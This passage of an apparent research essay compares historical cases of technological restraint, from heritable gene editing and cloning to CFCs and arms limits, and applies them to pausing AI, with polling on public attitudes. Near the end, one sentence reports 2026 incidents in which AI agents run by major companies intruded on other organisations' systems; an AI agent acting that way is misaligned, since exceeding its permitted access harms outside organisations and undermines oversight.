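European countries went further. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty of the Council of Europe, allows doctors to alter a person's genes only if they do not aim to change the genes of any descendants. A 1998 protocol bans human cloning. About 30 of the Council's 46 members have ratified the convention. Germany and Britain have not, but both have their own bans. The European Union has just loosened its rules on gene-edited plants but still forbids clinical trials that would make heritable changes to people.

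In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. Seventy-five of these countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none of the 96 explicitly allowed it.

The main American barrier to heritable gene editing is a rider, a short passage in the annual law that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants to test a new drug on people normally applies to the FDA and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The rider, which appears in the 2026 funding text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2025), forbids the FDA to spend money even on acknowledging an application that involves a heritably modified embryo. Any such application counts as never received, so the 30-day period never starts.

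Congress first passed the rider in 2015 and must renew it every year. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full committee soon restored it. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House passed it again in June 2026 as part of the next year's funding bill. The government is now running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The rider is probably still in force, because an earlier draft of the stopgap kept the previous year's conditions, as stopgaps usually do (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). If the rider lapsed, the FDA could consider applications but would not have to approve them.

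Patents also allow private enforcement. *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (Undark, 2026) reports that the Broad Institute, a research centre that licenses some of the most precise editing tools, said its written licences prohibit using them to modify the human germline, the cells that pass DNA to the next generation. But universities don't need a written licence for their own research.

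### He Jiankui's edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, China, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born the following year. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already wash a man's sperm to prevent him from infecting his children, so the girls took on the risks of editing for very little benefit.

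Several safeguards had failed. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade using edited embryos to start a pregnancy but set no serious penalty. Chinese investigators concluded that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval and raised his own money to avoid supervision. Several American scientists knew of his plans or of the pregnancy, and some advised him against going ahead, but none raised the alarm publicly. Professional norms could make him unpopular afterwards, but they could stop him only if someone who knew reported him.

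More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment almost at once, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. In 2021 China changed its criminal law so that anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can face up to seven years in prison. He has since returned to gene-editing research without support from the Chinese government, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025).

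Nobody else has openly created gene-edited children since He Jiankui. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced a plan to edit embryos for deaf couples, but Russia's health ministry called such work premature and he did not start a pregnancy. The lack of other known cases is only partly reassuring, since an edited child looks like any other and He Jiankui's experiment came to light because he wanted recognition for it. He Jiankui told The New York Times (2026) that all three children from his experiment were healthy, but no independent scientist has examined them.

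### Unsafe, but also rarely needed

Early gene-editing methods were too dangerous. In 2020 Dieter Egli, a geneticist at Columbia University, and his colleagues tried to repair a mutation that causes blindness in human embryos with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. The repair failed in about half the embryos, and some lost an entire chromosome.

In June 2026, Egli's team reported altering two genes without the widespread damage they had seen before. They used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) explains why this caused less damage: early embryos repair damage to one strand well but often fail to repair a break in both. Base editing still left some embryos as mosaics, in which only some cells carried the change. A clinic can remove only a few cells for testing, so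 it could pass an embryo whose other cells carried the wrong DNA.

Safety cannot fully explain the restraint, because doctors have used related tools on patients despite the risks. In 2023 the FDA approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease. But such treatments help people who are already ill, whereas most couples who might edit embryos to avoid passing on a genetic disease have an alternative. They can use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test their embryos and implant one without the disease. Editing would help only where every embryo would inherit the disease, for instance because each parent has two faulty copies of the same gene.

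Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year, or about one in 300,000, involve parents who cannot avoid passing on a disorder by screening embryos. For nearly everyone else, restraint on editing means little more than the trouble of screening, although women who produce few embryos might need fewer rounds of IVF if doctors could repair the faulty ones.

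Screening mostly reconciles Jones's model with lasting limits on a technology that could prevent disease. In the model, even very rich people accept large risks for longer lives, but where screening is available, editing would save few additional lives. A British exception supports this explanation. Some women carry disease in their mitochondria, small structures in the cell with their own DNA, and screening cannot always help them. In 2015 Britain legalised mitochondrial donation, which replaces the faulty structures with a donor's, and doctors reported the first eight babies in 2025. Girls born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to their own children, so Britain permitted a heritable change when patients needed it and regulators judged it safe enough.

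Ethical objections matter more in the United States, where opponents of embryo research helped create the rider. The rider has also blocked mitochondrial donation, even though some American families could benefit. Elsewhere, it is hard to separate ethical objections from doubts about safety, because both have been reasons for restraint. If editing becomes reliable, it will be easier to see how much of the restraint depended on ethics alone.

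Cloning has even less medical use. Infertile people can usually turn to donated eggs or sperm, and a clone of a dead child would be a different person. The risks are also severe. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos made from foetal cells and only two babies survived. Some rich people do pay companies around $50,000 to clone a pet they loved. The only group to claim it had cloned a baby, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, never produced proof.

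### Start-ups and a call for ten more years

The medical case is weak, so some supporters argue for enhancement instead. Max Berry, a biotechnology entrepreneur, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that heritable modification was "only for enhancement", and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Concern about AI can also become a reason to abandon restraint on gene editing. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped to organise the meeting, told Undark that he hoped a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of surviving AI.

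Editing embryos to make cleverer babies is probably still far off. Thousands of genes each influence intelligence slightly, and Egli thinks there may be a limit of about five edits per embryo. Parents can already pay companies to rank their embryos by predicted intelligence, but this is a weaker substitute, and geneticists say the predictions are inaccurate.

Three American companies with plans to edit embryos attracted attention in 2025.

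- Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It told reporters that it was not preparing to implant an edited embryo, according to Particle News' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo Editing Startup Preventive*. Katherine Long, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told KQED that it was exploring other jurisdictions for its research, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal.
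- Bootstrap Bio, in California, planned to begin human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project. Its co-founder had talked of testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a Honduran economic zone with loose rules on trials. The company closed in late 2025.
- Manhattan Genomics, in New York, wanted Congress to revise the rider. It has also closed. Its co-founder, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics in March 2026 and promised to work only in the United States, under an independent ethics board. By September the new company was testing its methods in cells, as Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports.

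Tie has suggested using state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as another way around the federal barrier, according to *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, an article from the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes heritable editing. This route looks doubtful because state laws do not override federal drug law.

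In May 2025 three organisations that represent scientists and companies working on gene and cell therapies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. ISCT (2025), one of the three, cited the lack of evidence that it is safe, its few uses and the absence of an ethical consensus. The call has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*). The organisations repeated it in November 2025, after reports about the start-ups.

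Their members also have a commercial interest in restraint. A disaster with an edited baby could discredit the treatments they sell, and successful embryo editing might eventually leave them with fewer patients. Olson's theory predicts that such a group would support restraint. But scientists with nothing to sell had reached the same conclusion at international summits in 2015, 2018 and 2023, so commercial interest is at most a secondary reason.

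Professional opinion may be softening. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist, advises Preventive, as does an inventor of an advanced form of CRISPR. In an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a columnist reports hearing from scientists who privately favour a more liberal approach but are mostly too timid to speak up. No country appears to have explicitly legalised starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, although South Africa's 2024 research guidelines prompted a dispute over whether they allowed it.

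### Can rich investors outbid the public?

After Asilomar, scientists obeyed the NIH because they needed its money. The American government does not fund research on human embryos, so it has no grants to withdraw from people who edit them. Nucleus Genomics, an embryo-screening company, will support the next stage of Egli's work. In Britain, a team led by the University of Cambridge (2026) used base editing to study early embryos with money from the Wellcome charity and a public research council. The American government's refusal to pay for embryo research has given private investors more influence over the aims of that research.

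Public opinion is more divided than either side suggests. Armstrong and Berry both pointed to polling by the Pew Research Center. In the 2020 survey that Berry cited, majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth, but majorities in 16 also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. A median of only 14% across the countries accepted editing to make a baby more intelligent. Private funding therefore conflicts with public opinion most clearly when it supports enhancement.

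The sums are small for rich investors. Preventive's $30 million is much less than the usual cost of developing a drug, and Berry thought a well-funded group working abroad could implant edited embryos within one to two years. A single wealthy person could pay for that even if nearly everyone else objected. Growing wealth increases the number of such people, even if it makes the average citizen more cautious.

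So far this has led to more attempts than results. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio both closed, citing money problems and internal conflict, according to a WIRED article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Investors have little reason to put large sums into a product that no company can legally sell at home. Even well-funded companies would struggle to hire skilled doctors, who could lose their licences or go to prison. He Jiankui had enough money to break the restraint, but his punishment made it much harder for anyone else to recruit a team.

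If enhancement worked, it would create a different kind of pressure. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects many parents would use it reluctantly, for fear of leaving their children at a disadvantage. Lucas Harrington, a co-founder of Preventive, has estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Once a few rich families had shown that it worked, demand could spread quickly, even to people who had opposed it.

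### How the three restraints compare

| Question | Recombinant DNA | Human cloning | Heritable editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Mostly rich countries | Rich and poorer countries | Rich and poorer countries |
| Security | Made little difference | Made little difference | Made little difference |
| Defection pressure | Low at first; higher once companies wanted to make insulin | Low | Low for disease; possibly high for enhancement |
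| Outside competitors | Companies without NIH money | Fringe groups and unregulated clinics | Start-ups working in countries with weak rules |
| Enforcement | Professional reputation, then the loss of grants | Criminal law and funding bans | Criminal law, the American rider, patent licences and reputation |
| Verification | Colleagues and university committees | No international system | No international system; He revealed his own work |
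| Duration | Seven months | Since the 1990s in many countries | Since 1990 in Germany; one known breach, in 2018 |

AI Impacts lists human genetic engineering as a plausible case of resisted temptation but has not estimated the technology's value. Rich countries have probably had little temptation to use it to prevent disease, so three decades of near-total compliance are only modest evidence that people can resist a technology they badly want.

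National wealth does not explain which countries held back, since China had much lower incomes than the United States but still punished He Jiankui severely. Wealth matters more for how much people lose through restraint, because people in rich countries have better access to screening. A 2020 report by the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society estimated that there might be thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa whose children would all inherit sickle cell disease. These couples have the most to gain from editing, but few of them could afford the IVF it requires.

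## What the historical cases have in common and where they differ

The restraints that lasted longest in the six cases mostly required little sacrifice from the people who kept them. The table below lists biological and nuclear weapons separately because their outcomes differed so much. "Unfinished" means the restraint was still in force in December 2026.

| Case | Wealth | Security | Defection pressure | Outside competitors | Enforcement | Duration | What ended or weakened it |
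|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Poor | High until 1853 | Low | Western powers, far away | The shogunate | About 170 or 250 years, depending on the starting date; ended | American warships, then civil war |
| Old Order Amish | Live in rich countries | High, but others provide it | Moderate, mainly for businesses | Non-Amish neighbours and firms | Shunning | Nearly a century for cars; unfinished | Mobile phones and business needs loosened some rules |
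| Nuclear power in rich democracies | Rich | High until 2022 in Europe | Low until energy prices rose | Countries that kept their reactors | Laws, regulation and dismantling | Austria 48 years, unfinished; Belgium 22 years, ended | Fear of energy shortages |
| GM crops in Europe | Rich | High | Low | Farmers in the Americas | EU law and supermarkets | 28 years; unfinished | Looser rules for gene-edited plants from 2028 |
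| Biological weapons | United States rich, Soviet Union much poorer | Rivals, but nuclear weapons deterred attack | Low for the United States, higher for the Soviet Union | States outside the convention; terrorists | American law; little internationally | 57 years for the United States; unfinished | The Soviet Union cheated, but American restraint survived |
| Nuclear arms limits | The same two countries, both richer by the end | Each could destroy the other | Low, then higher as China's arsenal grew | Mainly China | The threat of a matching build-up | 1972–2026, with gaps; ended | The war in Ukraine and China's growing arsenal |
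| Human cloning and heritable editing | Rich and poorer countries | Made little difference | Low for disease, possibly high for enhancement | Start-ups abroad and fringe clinics | Criminal law, funding bans and reputation | Since the 1990s in many countries; unfinished | One known breach, in 2018; private investors are now interested |

There are too few cases to measure how much any one condition matters, such as whether wealth makes restraint slightly more likely or twice as likely. Wealth, security, small benefits, weak rivals and strong enforcement can each be present or absent, which makes 32 possible combinations, and the table covers only a handful. The conditions also tend to occur together, since most rich countries are secure. And every case was included because somebody held back. A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. Tokugawa Japan was poor, for example, so a society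 does not need to be rich to hold back for two centuries.

### Testing five explanations

Rich societies have found restraint easy to afford. Germany's reactor closures and Europe's refusal of GM crops each cost well under 1% of national income a year. But poorer societies have also held back, as India did with GM aubergines, and some rich ones have not. France built reactors, and the United States, which is richer still, planted GM crops on a huge scale. India and Europe had little in common except the low cost of restraint.

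No rich country in the table sustained a very costly restraint for decades. Italy's pro-nuclear government put the cost of the 1987 referendum at €50 billion, but even that is about €2.4 billion a year, or roughly 0.2% of the economy. The Amish come closest, because they forgo cars and high school, but they are a religious minority whose members can leave. The cases therefore don't settle whether wealth makes people willing to bear a large loss for safety, as Jones's model predicts.

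The evidence that security matters is better, because two restraints weakened soon after security did, while wealth had hardly changed. The shogunate began to rearm within two years of Perry's arrival, and Belgium postponed its nuclear exit within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine. However, Nixon gave up biological weapons in the middle of the Cold War, Taiwan closed its last reactor despite the threat of a blockade, and a very secure United States decided to leave the ABM Treaty in 2001. Security seems to matter most when a technology provides defence or essential supplies, and it made no visible difference to restraint on cloning.

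The size of the benefit given up explains more of the results than any other factor. The United States had little use for biological weapons, Europe had little need for GM crops because it already had surplus food, and few people want to be cloned. Large benefits also explain several failures. Brazilian farmers planted illegal GM soy when it paid well, and biologists resisted the rules on recombinant DNA once they were racing to make insulin. The INF Treaty is the main exception, because both sides gave up missiles they valued.

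However, it is easy to call a benefit small after people have given it up. Soviet leaders, for instance, thought biological weapons were worth having. Restraint can also make a technology less useful. Korzekwa points out that opponents of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but that the evidence is missing because of opposition to even small experiments.

A rival threatens restraint only if its gain is a serious loss for those who hold back. A lack of capable rivals helped Tokugawa Japan maintain its restraint, and the American and Soviet limits held while China's arsenal was small. But Europeans refused GM crops for decades while American farmers grew them, and the Amish maintain their restraint while competing every day with businesses that use computers. Outsiders who used the technology even made some restraints easier to keep, by selling nuclear electricity to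 Italy and GM feed to European farmers, and by driving the Amish to work. A country that gives up a weapon cannot rely on its rival in this way.

The most strongly enforced restraints have not always lasted longest. New START had inspectors and lasted 15 years, while American restraint on biological weapons has lasted 57 years under a convention that has none. This comparison is biased against inspections, because governments insist on them mainly where they expect a strong temptation to cheat. Enforcement looks more effective within single cases. The shogunate's punishments kept heavily armed villages from shooting at each other, and imprisoning He Jiankui made it harder for anyone else to recruit a team.

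### Why restraints begin and why they last

Most of the restraints began with a particular fear or quarrel. Chernobyl turned Italians against nuclear power, mad cow disease made Europeans distrust food regulators, and gossip over the lines led Amish families in Lancaster to disconnect their telephones. The shoguns wanted to keep the lords weak. None of these people restrained a technology because they had just become rich or safe, although wealth and safety may have made some of them more willing to act on their fears.

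Korzekwa finds that opponents of a technology keep citing such "warning shots" for decades. Critics of vaccine challenge trials, for instance, still mention the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for forty years. Korzekwa is unsure whether these events cause opposition or only provide memorable examples for people who would object anyway. The speed of Germany's reversal after Fukushima suggests that such events cause some opposition.

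Once a restraint is in place, people organise their work and money around it. German utilities had planned for so long to close their reactors that they did so even after most of the public had changed its mind. The American army had converted its biological weapons laboratories long before it had proof of Soviet cheating. European producers of "GM-free" food now have a market to protect. Restraint can therefore outlast both the fear that started it and the public support it once had.

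### Who does the enforcing

| Enforcer | What a violator loses | What helps | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers | Land, freedom or life | There are few powerful people to watch | The shogunate changed its mind when it needed guns itself |
| Congregations | The company and help of neighbours | Members see one another every day | Phones are easy to hide, and people who never join are exempt |
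| Statutes | Money, freedom or the right to sell | Violators need a visible plant or an open market | Brazilian farmers ignored the ban, and parliaments can repeal laws |
| Consumers | Sales | Labels show what is in the product | Shoppers cannot see which animals ate GM feed |
| Professions | Reputation, jobs and grants | A few laboratories know one another | Scientists who knew He's plans did not report him publicly |
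| Rival states | Their military advantage, when the rival builds more | Satellites can count the weapons | The Soviet Union hid its germ laboratories |

Professions can act fastest, as biologists did when they paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, but that pause lasted only seven months. Statutes take longer to pass but can last for decades. Congregations have an advantage over both because their members have promised to obey and those who disagree can leave.

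Rival states have the crudest penalty for cheating, because answering it with an arms build-up ends the restraint for both sides. When an Amish district shuns a member, everyone else can go on obeying the rules. The threat of a build-up can deter cheating, but it cannot repair an agreement once one side has broken it.

Most of the six cases are at least partial successes, so they offer little evidence of when enforcement fails. Anders Sandberg also looks at failures in *Differential Technology Development*. He finds that bans can work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, if few people want it, or if one body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail if people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, if the incentives are strong, or if many parties are involved. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because software is easy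 to copy and send abroad. A 2006 American law on online gambling did better by stopping banks and card companies from processing the payments. Gamblers could still get round it, but no large industry developed to serve them.

Sandberg also finds that bans affect research and business more than they affect the technology itself. Bans on recreational drugs sharply reduced scientific research on the drugs, but production and use remained widespread. Scientists and companies usually work in the open and want funding and a good reputation, whereas drug dealers already break the law. A ban on developing something new may therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on something criminals already know how to make.

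### The Montreal Protocol

Nearly every country gave up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. AI Impacts lists this as a plausible case of resisted temptation but has not investigated it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported severe seasonal ozone losses over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed that rich countries would stop using CFCs completely by 1996.

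Governments could tighten the rules because industry was finding substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, had long resisted regulation but came to support international limits in 1986, and it could expect to sell the replacements. The benefits of restraint also far exceeded the cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and yield more than $3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated that the country would have gained more than $1 trillion even if it had acted alone.

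Poorer countries had less reason to join, since they used few CFCs and wanted cheap refrigerators. The protocol gave them until 2010 to stop, and rich countries have paid more than $4 billion into a fund that helps them switch. Such payments by rich countries for others' restraint barely appear in the six cases. The protocol also forbade members to trade CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so a country that refused to join lost both suppliers and customers, while members continued their own restraint. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

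Cheating on the CFC ban was hard to hide because the gases collect in the atmosphere, where scientists can measure them without anyone's permission, whereas no comparable signal would reveal a hidden germ laboratory. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012. The next year Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities promised to act, and emissions soon fell sharply.

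### Supersonic flight over land

Since 1973, the United States has banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over its territory without special permission. Military test flights had caused sonic booms that annoyed people and damaged property, according to Aerospace America, a magazine for aerospace engineers. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a Federal Aviation Administration proposal to repeal the ban, states that researchers in 1973 could not say how much exposure to booms was acceptable. The agency wanted to prevent the booms rather than the speed itself, and it thought quiet supersonic flight might one day be possible.

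The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land took little from airlines at first. The Anglo-French Concorde was the only supersonic airliner that could have used American routes for long, and it burned so much fuel that only two airlines ever bought it. It kept flying across the Atlantic until 2003. The long-run loss is harder to judge, because the ban closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles and so gave manufacturers less reason to design a better aircraft. The FAA expects repeal to save about $2.4 million in processing applications, but that figure excludes the value of the flights that never happened. The ban never applied to military aircraft, so the government could still use supersonic speed for defence.

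The restraint lasted more than half a century partly because nobody with much influence needed to end it. The FAA proposed noise standards for supersonic aircraft in 1990 and withdrew the proposal four years later. On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban. *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives the deadline as 3 December 2025. The agency missed it and published its proposal on 2 July 2026. By early December 2026 it had not issued a final rule, so the ban was still in force. In March the House of Representatives had passed a bill to force the change, and in July a Senate committee had approved its own version. The House bill's sponsor, Congressman Troy Nehls, wanted to ensure that the country "doesn't fall behind our foreign adversaries", according to his office's *House Passes Nehls' Bill to Allow for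 Supersonic Flight* (2026).

The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on harm, so aircraft could fly faster than sound if the sonic boom's pressure stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot at ground level. One way to meet this limit is to fly only slightly faster than sound at high altitude, because warmer air below can bend the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground.

Several restraints have weakened when a new version of the technology lacked the feature that the old rule restricted. Mobile phones needed no wire to an Amish house, and many gene-edited plants contain no foreign genes. People then had to decide whether they had objected to that feature or to the technology itself.

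### The lessons from AI Impacts

Korzekwa's lessons are based on Jeffrey Heninger's research into nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials, although Heninger may not agree with all of them. The vaccine case involved the largest loss of life. Challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought Covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner, but the first one for Covid began only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts estimates the loss at $1–10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives. The vaccine companies could not have kept much of that value, because demand would have been about as high a month later.

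Korzekwa thinks social norms were responsible for much of the restraint, especially when they backed up enforceable rules. If Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of regulators, it would have risked its standing in medicine and perhaps its existence, a far worse penalty than a fine. These norms vary by country. Building a reactor is much more acceptable in France than in Italy, and a company might be welcome abroad for something that would disgrace it at home.

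Scientists can have a large influence early on, because their communities are small and pay attention to a few prestigious members. Research on cooling the planet with particles was close to taboo until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prizewinner who had studied the ozone layer, published a paper on it. Within two years the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold. Because scientists also work across borders, Korzekwa expects their norms to spread further than national laws.

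Some of the restraints in these cases might carry over to AI. Norms could help if the public came to see building AI in violation of the rules as no better than experimenting on people without their consent. But Korzekwa (2023) doubted that a taboo on research would work in a field where so many people had already built their careers. Data centres would also be harder to inspect than reactors, because a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine. Limits on selling a technology usually slow its development, but an AI company might be able to build dangerous systems while releasing very little.

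### Has anyone given up something as valuable as advanced AI?

The most serious objection to applying these cases to AI is that the restricted technologies were worth too little. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that attempts to stop a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. In their view, countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas worked about as well, and human cloning because it would take decades to give anyone an edge. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs, so they benefit if readers think resistance is pointless. Their argument does not depend on their motives, however.

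A rough calculation supports their point about the size of the temptation. If advanced AI raised economic growth from 2% a year to 10%, as Jones assumes, a country that went without it would have less than half the income of its rivals after ten years. None of the six cases involved a national loss nearly that large.

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the claim is unfalsifiable, because whenever people hold back from a technology, Barnett and colleagues can say that its advantages were not decisive. Drago, who also co-founded an AI company, points to renewable energy, which governments subsidised long before it could compete with coal. This is good evidence that people can change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding one up, but it doesn't show them giving one up.

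Drago is right that judging a technology's value afterwards makes the claim too easy to defend. Cloning looks unimportant now, but Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that between 1997 and 2002 *WIRED* routinely presented it as a future everyone should get used to. A fair test needs a technology whose advantage was obvious in advance.

Barnett and colleagues propose nuclear weapons as a case of restraint, and the record is mixed. Nine states have them despite decades of efforts to stop their spread. Many more could have built them and chose not to, including Germany, Japan and South Korea. But those three have American protection, which gives them much of the benefit of a bomb. South Africa destroyed six finished bombs around 1990, as the war in neighbouring Angola wound down and the threat to South Africa faded. States can evidently forgo even an overwhelming military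 advantage, but usually when an ally or a safer region gives them security instead.

Matching these successes might not be enough for AI. Korzekwa notes that the danger from most past technologies grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear plants were about twice as dangerous as one. A partial ban on reactors therefore removed part of the risk. With AI, a single powerful system might endanger the whole world. Sandberg finds that none of the bans he surveys was fully effective. China could tighten its law after He Jiankui's experiment, but a single violation of a ban on superintelligence might leave no chance to do the same.

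## Restraint on AI in 2026

By early December 2026, no government or leading company had paused the development of more powerful AI. Many people in rich countries wanted a pause, but the companies and governments that could pause development stood to lose far more than those in most of the historical cases.

### Who wants AI to slow down

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, though the size of the majority depends on the question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The lowest figure comes from a mid-September poll by CBS News and YouGov, which asked 2,051 adults what companies should do about the speed of AI research. Only 12% wanted them to stop, and 43% wanted them to slow down. A week later, Quinnipiac University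 asked 1,202 adults whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", and 30% chose stopping and 47% slowing down. Differences in how the pollsters recruit people may explain some of the gap, but the mention of safety probably also attracted some people who would not support delay for its own sake.

Most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly before this year's security incidents, in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. The share was 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, and 64% in late September, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. In 2023, about 60% of Americans supported the open letter's call for a six-month pause, as *Are we Doomed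 to an AI Race?* notes, but no pause followed.

Opinion is more evenly split in other rich countries. A September 2026 poll for Politico, described by the Ukrainian news site Irta-fax, surveyed more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Between 45% and 51% thought AI was already advanced enough and that work on stronger systems should pause, while 31% to 40% wanted the work to continue.

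Surveys that include poorer countries mostly ask whether people worry about AI, not whether they want to pause it. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers about 33,000 adults in 25 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between hypothetical plans for regulating AI, some prioritizing safety and others innovation.

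| Survey | What it asked | Most worried or cautious | Least worried or cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, early 2025 | Are you more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, where about half are mainly concerned | South Korea, 16% |
| Ipsos, spring 2025, in Stanford HAI | Do AI products make you nervous or excited? | North America and much of Europe | China and Indonesia |
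| Public First, 2026, in GZERO Media | Will AI make society better or worse? | United States and Canada, then France, Britain and Germany | Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, December 2025 | Which plan for regulating AI do you prefer? | Britain, Germany and the United States | China and India |

Some of these answers probably depend on the wording. When Ipsos and Google asked people to choose either advancing science and medicine or protecting industries through regulation, 58% chose science and medicine. Gallup found that people felt more positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

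### Wealth, culture, trust or jobs?

Rich Western countries are among the most worried in every row of the table, as Jones's account would predict, but rich Asian countries do not fit the pattern. Singapore is richer per person than the United States, but its people are more excited than nervous. South Korea is nearly as rich as Italy, but the share of its people who are mainly concerned is about a third of Italy's. Brazil is much poorer than either, yet it is about as worried as Australia in Pew's survey, though it is among the most hopeful countries in Public First's.

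Within countries, better-off people are often less cautious about AI. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, find that in about half of the 25 countries, people with less education are more likely to be mainly concerned. Lundgren and Tallberg find that support for regulating AI rises with income, but that highly educated, well-paid professionals and managers put safety ahead of innovation less firmly than other people do. This fits poorly with Jones's model, in which richer people are more careful. However, the surveys test the model only loosely, because they cover AI in general and the model concerns the risk of death.

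Lack of awareness doesn't explain why people in poorer countries worry less about AI either. Only 14% of Indians have heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of Germans, but in many countries the people who have heard the most are also the most excited about it. In 18 of the 25 countries, older adults are more worried than the young, who mostly grew up richer, which counts against post-material values as the explanation.

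Attitudes toward AI may depend partly on culture, or at least language. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries, in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* also finds more nervousness in English-speaking countries, including Canada and Australia. Germans and French people are about as rich as Britons, so income cannot explain the gap. Possible explanations are that English speakers read many of the same news stories and that most of the leading AI companies are American.

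People tend to trust their government less to regulate AI in countries where worry about AI is higher. Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in the Ipsos survey, compared with 81% of Singaporeans. In Pew's survey, 22% of Greeks trust their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 89% of Indians. But people who like AI are more likely to trust their country to regulate it, so enthusiasm may produce some of the trust. Lundgren and Tallberg find that general trust in government makes no difference to whether a person supports regulation.

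Expectations about jobs fit the exceptions best. About two-thirds of Americans and Canadians expect AI to eliminate jobs, while more than 60% of people in Nigeria, Mexico and India expect it to create more jobs than it destroys. More than 60% of people in Japan and South Korea, two rich countries with shrinking workforces, expect the same. People seem to fear for their country's jobs more than for their own. Worldwide, 56% of workers think AI is unlikely to replace their own job within five years, and Lundgren and Tallberg find no link between people's occupations and their support for regulation.

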